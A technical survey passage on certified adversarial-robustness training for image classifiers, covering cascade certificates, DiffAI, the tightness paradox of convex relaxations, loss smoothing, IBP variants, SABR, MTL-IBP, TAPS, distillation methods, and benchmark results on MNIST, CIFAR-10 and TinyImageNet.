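They also trained for Euclidean balls, replacing the Cauchy variables with normal ones. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet reached a certified error of 48.04% at radius 36/255, which gives a ball of roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. On MNIST, the best single network reached a certified error of 55.47% at radius 1.58.

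### Cascades and their false certificates

To get around the regularising effect, Wong and colleagues trained a sequence of networks, which they called a cascade. The first network trains on all the examples, and each later one trains only on those that the earlier networks cannot certify. At test time, the first network that certifies an input supplies the label.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNets, the reported certified error fell from 46.11% to 36.41% at 2/255 and from 78.22% to 70.95% at 8/255. The clean error rose from 31.72% to 35.93% at 2/255 and fell slightly, to 70.77%, at 8/255.

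These cascade figures are not valid guarantees. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade can certify a false claim even if every network in it has a sound certificate. Suppose the first network cannot certify an input x, and the second certifies it as a cat. The second network will label every input in the ball around x a cat. But the ball may contain another input that the first network certifies as a dog. The cascade uses the first network's label there, so its output changes within the ball, which neither network's certificate rules out.

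The problem also occurs in practice. Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The figures below are accuracies, so higher is better:

| Dataset and network | ε | Certified, best single network | Claimed by the cascade | Cascade correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Small, exact training | 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, Large | 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
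| CIFAR-10, Small | 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, Large | 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, Small | 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

The MNIST cascades' accuracy collapsed under attack, probably because the later networks had trained on only a small, difficult part of the data and could give almost any answer on the remaining digits. The CIFAR-10 cascades did better. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade almost always has lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of its best single member, but this was true in only 7 of their 15 cases, all 7 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may still be more robust than single networks, but nobody has proved it, and a stronger attack could lower their accuracy further.

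The ResNet cascades behind the 36.41% and 70.95% figures could not be tested, because the released versions for ℓ∞ balls contain only one network each. The theorem still removes the cascades' guarantee, but it does not affect the single-network figures.

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as a sound alternative. The ensemble certifies its winning label only if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. Only networks without a certificate can change their answer within the ball, so this condition covers the worst case. In a thought experiment, three networks that each certify half of the examples could together certify three quarters, if two of them certify each of those examples. On real datasets, the team found this improvement hard to achieve.

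### DiffAI

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, a certified training method that passes a box or zonotope through the network and computes a loss from the worst scores in the final set. The operations on centres and generators are differentiable, so the weights can be trained by backpropagation. With a full zonotope and DeepZ's ReLU step, this loss would equal Wong and Kolter's robust loss, because the bounds on the margins are equal.

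A full zonotope needs hundreds of generators for every training image, so DiffAI also includes hybrid zonotopes, which keep only some of the shared noise symbols and put the remaining error in a separate term for each neuron.

In 2019, Mirman and colleagues added layers that change the analysis but not the network's output. A correlation layer turns the individual error terms of selected neurons into shared symbols without changing the set, so later affine layers can cancel those errors. A decorrelation layer does the reverse to save time. On a 12-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a few well-placed layers raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% and lengthened an epoch from 130 to 220 seconds. With many more of these layers, an epoch took 345 seconds and certified accuracy was 19.2%.

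In a very deep untrained network, the bounds can grow exponentially from layer to layer until the numbers overflow, leaving no loss to minimise. On an 18-layer network, the standard recipe reached only 10.2% clean accuracy, about chance. Training on smaller boxes, placed at random within the ball and enlarged over time, raised clean accuracy to 28.5%, with 20.5% certified accuracy.

The same approach worked at sizes that nobody had certified before:

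| Network | Neurons | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer residual network | 312,000 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 748,000 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 967,000 | 36.4% | 21.9% |

Wong and colleagues' best single network had reached 21.8% certified accuracy at this radius, with 28.7% clean accuracy. The largest networks in the table had similar certified accuracy and higher clean accuracy, although their training used boxes almost entirely and kept correlations only for the final affine layer.

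## Why training with tighter bounds often certified less

DiffAI used boxes to train its largest networks because boxes are cheap, but boxes can also give better results. Jovanović and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on MNIST with five different relaxations, and certified each result at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation that had trained it:

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
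|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid boxes | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with intervals for the hidden bounds | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotope, or the dual with fixed α | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Each tightness score is the area under a curve showing the percentage of test images certified at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07 on a normally trained network. Dividing a score by 100 gives the average certified radius, capped at 0.07, which was 0.030 for the zonotope and 0.0073 for intervals. Yet when used for training, the zonotope ended up 17 points behind intervals.

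### Better weights that training misses

If training always found the weights with the highest certified accuracy, switching to a strictly tighter relaxation could never lower that accuracy. This is the first theorem in Jovanović and colleagues. A strictly tighter relaxation gives bounds that are all at least as good on every network, so with the looser relaxation's best weights it certifies all the same images and perhaps more.

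Hybrid boxes are strictly tighter than intervals, so they would certify at least 86.8% on the network that interval training produced. Training with hybrid boxes reached only 83.7%, which means gradient descent did not find the better weights that existed.

The theorem doesn't cover the zonotope, which is not strictly tighter than intervals: in the running example, intervals gave the better lower bound on o. So the 17-point gap could partly come from the final certification, if interval training produces networks that suit intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removed this possibility for some other relaxations by certifying every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier. On a very small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, interval training still reached 77.23%, while training with DeepPoly, which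 uses the same relaxation as CROWN, reached 66.69%.

### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes, and a network with one trainable number w is enough to show the first. Let x range over [-1, 1] and let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w up to 1, the lowest output is exactly 1. The relaxations give these lower bounds:

| w | Intervals | Zonotope | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
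| -0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| -0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, because its area rule switches the lower line's slope from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can't account for this jump because the gradient only reflects how the bound changes locally. At w = 0.1, the gradient points toward a larger w, although decreasing w slightly would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1.

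Bounds from hybrid boxes jump at a different place. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1] and the network subtracts two identical copies of ReLU(x + w), so its output is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, a hybrid box gives each copy a separate interval [0, 1 + w], so the lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become always on, the hybrid box switches to exact affine forms, and the bound jumps to 0. Just below w = 1, a gradient step to raise the lower bound decreases w, moving it away from the jump.

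The zonotope relaxation is continuous. As ℓ rises to 0, its slope u/(u − ℓ) approaches 1 and the new error term shrinks to 0, which matches the rule for a ReLU that is always on. As u falls to 0, the slope and the error term both approach 0, which matches the rule for a ReLU that is always off. Interval bounds are also continuous.

### Slopes that bend the loss

The zonotope's weakness is that its slope depends on the weights. In the table, its bound is (1 + w²)/2, which is lowest at w = 0, although the true minimum doesn't change.

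Such a dip can trap gradient descent. Suppose the constant 1 in the example is replaced with 0.2·w, and training tries to raise the lowest output. The interval bound rises steadily with w. For w between -1 and 1, the zonotope bound is 0.2·w − (1 − w²)/2, which falls until w = -0.2 and then rises. If training starts at w = -0.5, the gradient moves w down to -1, and training stops there because the bound is lower on both sides. The bound at w = -1 is -0.2, whereas at w = 2 it would be 1.4.

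Jovanović and colleagues call this second property sensitivity and measure it by how complicated the bound can become as a function of the weights. They move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient. Interval bounds and hybrid boxes remain piecewise linear in δ. In the zonotope and CROWN, every unstable ReLU multiplies by a ratio of two bounds, and every affine layer adds up many such ratios with different denominators. The result is a ratio of two polynomials. For layers of M neurons, its degree can reach

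2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹

where B is the number of hidden layers minus one. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is 60,000, compared with 1 for intervals. Using intervals for CROWN's hidden bounds reduces it to 20,100. These figures are worst cases, and a function of high degree need not have many false peaks, so they show only what could go wrong. On a real MNIST network, though, the zonotope's loss became strongly non-linear very early in training.

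### How far the two properties explain the results

Hybrid boxes have jumps, the zonotope is sensitive, and the two versions of CROWN have both problems. Intervals, the last of the five relaxations, have neither. Jovanović and colleagues ran six comparisons on four datasets, and intervals won five. CROWN with interval hidden bounds won the other, by 41.1% to 40.4%, on a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals certified 29.0%, the zonotope 22.8% and hybrid boxes 20.0%. The ranking stayed the same when the team varied the initial weights, the optimiser, the learning rate and the regularisation.

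But knowing which of the two faults each method has isn't enough to predict how the methods that certified less rank among themselves. CROWN with interval hidden bounds certified more than the zonotope in all six comparisons, even though it has both faults and the zonotope has only one. The size of each fault must matter too, and the theory doesn't give a way to calculate that in advance.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately widened the intervals before each ReLU. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount at each end. The other widened them by less, but the amount jumped as the bounds changed. The second version is strictly tighter, so with a perfect optimiser it would do at least as well. With a maximum widening of 1, the fixed version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The jumping version certified 81.8% with one jump per unit, 79.0% with 300, and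 57.0% with 1,000. Jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, but in this test it took hundreds of jumps per unit.

The team also tried to repair the tight relaxations, for instance by keeping CROWN's lower slope from switching. Each repair tended to worsen another property, and none of the repaired versions beat interval bounds.

### Too much regularisation, or too little

An older explanation, which Huan Zhang and others conjectured in 2020, is that tight relaxations regularise a network too much by constraining its weights. The zero filters that Wong and colleagues found in their networks are consistent with this. But interval bounds constrain a network even more, because they penalise the absolute size of every weight, without any cancellation between layers. If excessive regularisation were the only cause, interval bounds should have been the worst choice.

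Balauca and colleagues suggest that tight relaxations regularise too little at large radii. A large perturbation ball makes many ReLUs unstable, and only strong regularisation of the weights keeps the network easy to certify. They tested this on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Training from scratch with DeepPoly gave 25.25% certified accuracy, even with a method that smooths the loss, while interval training gave 29.12%. Continuing from the interval-trained weights with DeepPoly gave 29.25% and slightly higher clean accuracy, so the tight bound could slightly improve a well-regularised network but didn't produce one by itself.

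Whether tighter bounds certify less depends heavily on the radius. Jovanović and colleagues compared the relaxations only at large radii, 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the colour images. At 2/255 on the same type of five-layer network, the tighter relaxation certified more: Balauca and colleagues certified 53.16% after ordinary training with DeepPoly and 45.36% after interval training.

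Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found a similar pattern by automated search. They tuned CROWN-IBP, a method that starts with CROWN's output bounds and can shift gradually to pure interval bounds during training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search favoured settings that kept more weight on the CROWN bounds at the end of training, and one of the resulting networks reached 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 55.99% for tuned training with interval bounds alone. At 8/255, high certified accuracy required that weight to end near zero. The best earlier CROWN-IBP result at 2/255 was 57.11%, so poor tuning had hidden some of the advantage of keeping the CROWN bounds there.

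### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

If jumps and false peaks cause the trouble, smoothing the loss should help tight relaxations more than intervals. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random changes to them:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of L(θ + s·z), where z is random normal noise

Balauca and colleagues prove that the average is continuous and differentiable even if L is discontinuous. The noise level s must be large enough to smooth out poor local minima but small enough to preserve good ones.

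The average can't be computed exactly, but two methods estimate its gradient. PGPE, a method from reinforcement learning, picks a random change s·z to the weights θ, compares the loss at θ + s·z with the loss at θ − s·z, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It uses only loss values, so it works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the gradients at a few points near θ.

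The first set of tests used a tiny three-layer network. The figures are certified accuracies:

| Dataset | ε | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

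With PGPE, DeepPoly beats intervals in every row, as the optimisation account predicts. But DeepPoly with PGPE beats the best result from ordinary gradients only at the two small radii, and at 8/255 it does slightly worse than DeepPoly with ordinary gradients.

One PGPE training run on the MNIST network, which has only about 5,200 weights, took 304 GPU-hours. RGS is up to 40 times faster and takes only twice as much computation as ordinary DeepPoly training. On a wider five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million weights, RGS reached 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255, three percentage points more than the best interval-based method on that network. DeepPoly itself still takes too much computation to use on the seven-layer network, with 17 million weights, on which the best interval-based methods certify about 64%.

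The theory doesn't fully explain why RGS works. In the example with CROWN's jump, the gradient is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left, so an average of gradients can never be negative. At w = 0.1, RGS would move w to the right. PGPE compares values on both sides of the jump, and with a noise level of 0.1 it would estimate a slope of about -1.6 and move w to the left. So RGS can't be helping by detecting jumps, at least in this simple case. It may help by averaging out the sharp bends, or by adding noise, which helps the weights leave poor solutions.

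### Intervals with a gradual start

Most researchers kept using interval bounds and improved how they trained with them. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Sven Gowal and others made into a competitive training method in 2018, uses Wong and Kolter's robust loss but replaces the dual bounds with interval bounds. It takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Like Wong and Kolter's training, IBP starts with a small ball. It raises ε from zero to its final value, over hundreds of epochs in the original version. Meanwhile the objective shifts from the ordinary loss to the robust one:

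κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(interval loss), with κ falling from 1 towards 0

In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and others shortened the training schedule. They chose starting weights small enough to stop the intervals from growing layer by layer, added a regulariser for the early epochs, and used batch normalisation before every ReLU. Batch normalisation had loosened the dual bounds of Wong and colleagues, but it helps interval training by balancing active and inactive neurons.

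Later work often dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues restored it, used a search to choose how much ordinary loss to keep at the end of training, and got better networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP improved from 48.94% clean and 34.97% certified accuracy in Shi's version to 52.59% and 35.09% in theirs.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Interval training has a smooth but very pessimistic loss. Several newer methods make the loss less pessimistic by training on an estimate that may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Because that estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound, these methods rely on a strong verifier to prove robustness after training.

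SABR (2023) applies intervals to a small box instead of the whole ball. It first runs an attack to look for a bad input, then places the box around that input, shifting it if necessary to keep it inside the ball. In the running example's classifier, the true class scores 2.5 and the rival scores o. An attack finds the input (1, 0), where o = 2. SABR centres a box with 0.4 times the ball's radius at (0.6, 0) so that it stays inside the ball. Both pre-activations then range over [-0.2, 1.4], and intervals bound o by 2.8, compared with 4 for the whole ball.

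MTL-IBP (2024) keeps intervals over the whole ball but mixes their loss with the loss at the attacked input:

(1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(interval loss)

(This α is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with the slopes of the dual network.) For the same classifier, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guaranteed or assumed margin | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, whole ball | -1.5 | 1.70 |
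| Zonotope, whole ball | -0.5 | 0.97 |
| SABR, 0.4 times the radius | -0.3 | 0.85 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | – | 0.60 |
| SABR, 0.1 times the radius | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |

SABR and MTL-IBP approximate the true loss more closely than the zonotope does, without its changing slopes. Here their losses happen to stay above the true loss, but they could fall below it if the attack missed the worst input, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust.

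TAPS (2023) divides the network into two parts instead of dividing the input ball. Interval bounds on the first part's outputs form a box, and an attack searches that box for the values that most harm the second part's output. Interval errors can therefore build up only over the layers of the first part.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists the computation each method needs per batch, measured in ordinary training steps. SABR and MTL-IBP need the number of attack steps plus 2, so with an eight-step attack they take ten times as much computation as ordinary training. TAPS needs the equivalent of 46 training steps with eight attack steps, ten classes and a split halfway through the network, because it runs a separate attack for each class.

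On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these methods did much better than interval training. In CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that runs all of them in one code library, interval training certified 55.99% of test images, SABR 63.61%, the better of two TAPS variants 64.21% and MTL-IBP 64.41%. Clean accuracy also rose by about ten points. But at 8/255, all four certified between 35.2% and 35.5%.

Certified accuracy at the smaller radius depends heavily on the verifier. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of the images, and branch and bound raised that to 63.24%. At 8/255 the increase was only from 34.64% to 35.44%. But branch and bound is slow. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification would have taken 208 hours and identified the same networks as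 the best.

### Learning from a robust teacher

The newest variants also use a second network as a teacher. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack part of the MTL-IBP loss. It pushes the network's output on the attacked image towards the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives for the clean image, rather than towards the correct label. This gives the network a finite target, whereas a larger margin would always lower the loss on a label. The only added work per batch is one forward pass through the teacher.

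On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher classifies 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student classifies 79.21% of clean images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 65.08%. Its training took about seven hours on part of one A100 graphics card, and certification took three days.

CC-DIST, which Alessandro De Palma published in February 2026, makes the student imitate the teacher's internal features instead of its output. It usually gives higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. Its published certified accuracy at 2/255 is 64.60%, but Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they trained it in their own setup, mostly with their own settings. Because two runs of the same method can differ by 4.8 points, small differences between papers are weak evidence that one loss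 is better than another.

In AD-CERT, the mixing weight on the interval loss increases with the radius, from 0.01 at 2/255 to 0.5 at 8/255, and on MNIST from 0.0075 at ε = 0.1 to 0.5 at ε = 0.3. This fits the idea that large radii need the strong regularisation that intervals provide.

### Training on the zonotope itself

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) still uses zonotopes but changes how the gradient is computed. Where ordinary training computes one gradient for one output, set-based training passes a zonotope through the network and assigns a gradient to every point of the output set. Gradients that point towards the centre shrink the set. In the running example, if every output moved a tenth of the way to the centre, the range of o would shrink from [-1, 3] to [-0.8, 2.8].

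The paper reports robustness competitive with other methods. Each training example needs a full zonotope pass, which takes much more computation than interval bounds, but a small output set makes the trained network easy to verify. Another zonotope pass, which runs in polynomial time, can be enough for verification, while SABR and MTL-IBP rely on branch and bound.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues took this further in 2026 for barrier certificates, which prove that a physical system never reaches an unsafe state. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive on all unsafe states and not positive on any starting state. Wherever it is zero, its value must decrease as the system moves. The training loss has one term for each condition, computed from zonotope bounds, and a term reaches zero only when its bound proves the condition. A total loss of zero therefore proves that the certificate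 is valid, without a separate verifier. These were control problems, so they don't show whether zonotope training can catch up with interval training on images.

### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The table uses the same radii as the older experiments and adds TinyImageNet, a set of small colour photographs in 200 classes. It shows only ReLU networks, with the best results reported by Melis and colleagues and by Kaulen and colleagues, including those they list from earlier work. The figure in brackets in each cell is the same network's other accuracy.

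| Dataset | ε | Highest certified accuracy (clean) | Highest clean accuracy (certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53% (99.25%), AD-CERT | 99.25% (98.53%), AD-CERT |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.00% (98.52%), IBP | 98.85% (93.98%), AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.08% (79.21%), AD-CERT | 81.96% (64.11%), SABR |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84% (53.69%), AD-CERT | 56.06% (34.26%), SABR |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 30.67% (39.75%), MTL-IBP | 43.78% (27.88%), CC-DIST |

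One network in Kaulen's competition benchmark has a slightly higher certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. At 8/255, SortNet, a 2022 design that limits how fast the outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. SortNet does worse than the best ReLU networks in the other four rows.

Training with plain intervals gives the best MNIST result at ε = 0.3 by only 0.02 percentage points, or two images out of 10,000, while retraining the same configuration with a different random seed can change a result by about half a point. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, since all the methods they tuned gave similar results at 8/255. At that radius, the best ReLU network certifies about 14 points more than the best single network that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018, but tuned IBP, at 35.35%, achieves nearly all of that gain.

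All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images that they report. Kaulen and colleagues did so too, for comparability, and then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the results were worse for every method. (Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.)

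Loose bounds explain little of the shortfall in certified accuracy at 8/255. The AD-CERT network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, less than a point above its certified accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could certify few additional images. Its teacher has the same architecture but reaches 41.99% under the same attack and classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly, 20 points more than the AD-CERT network.
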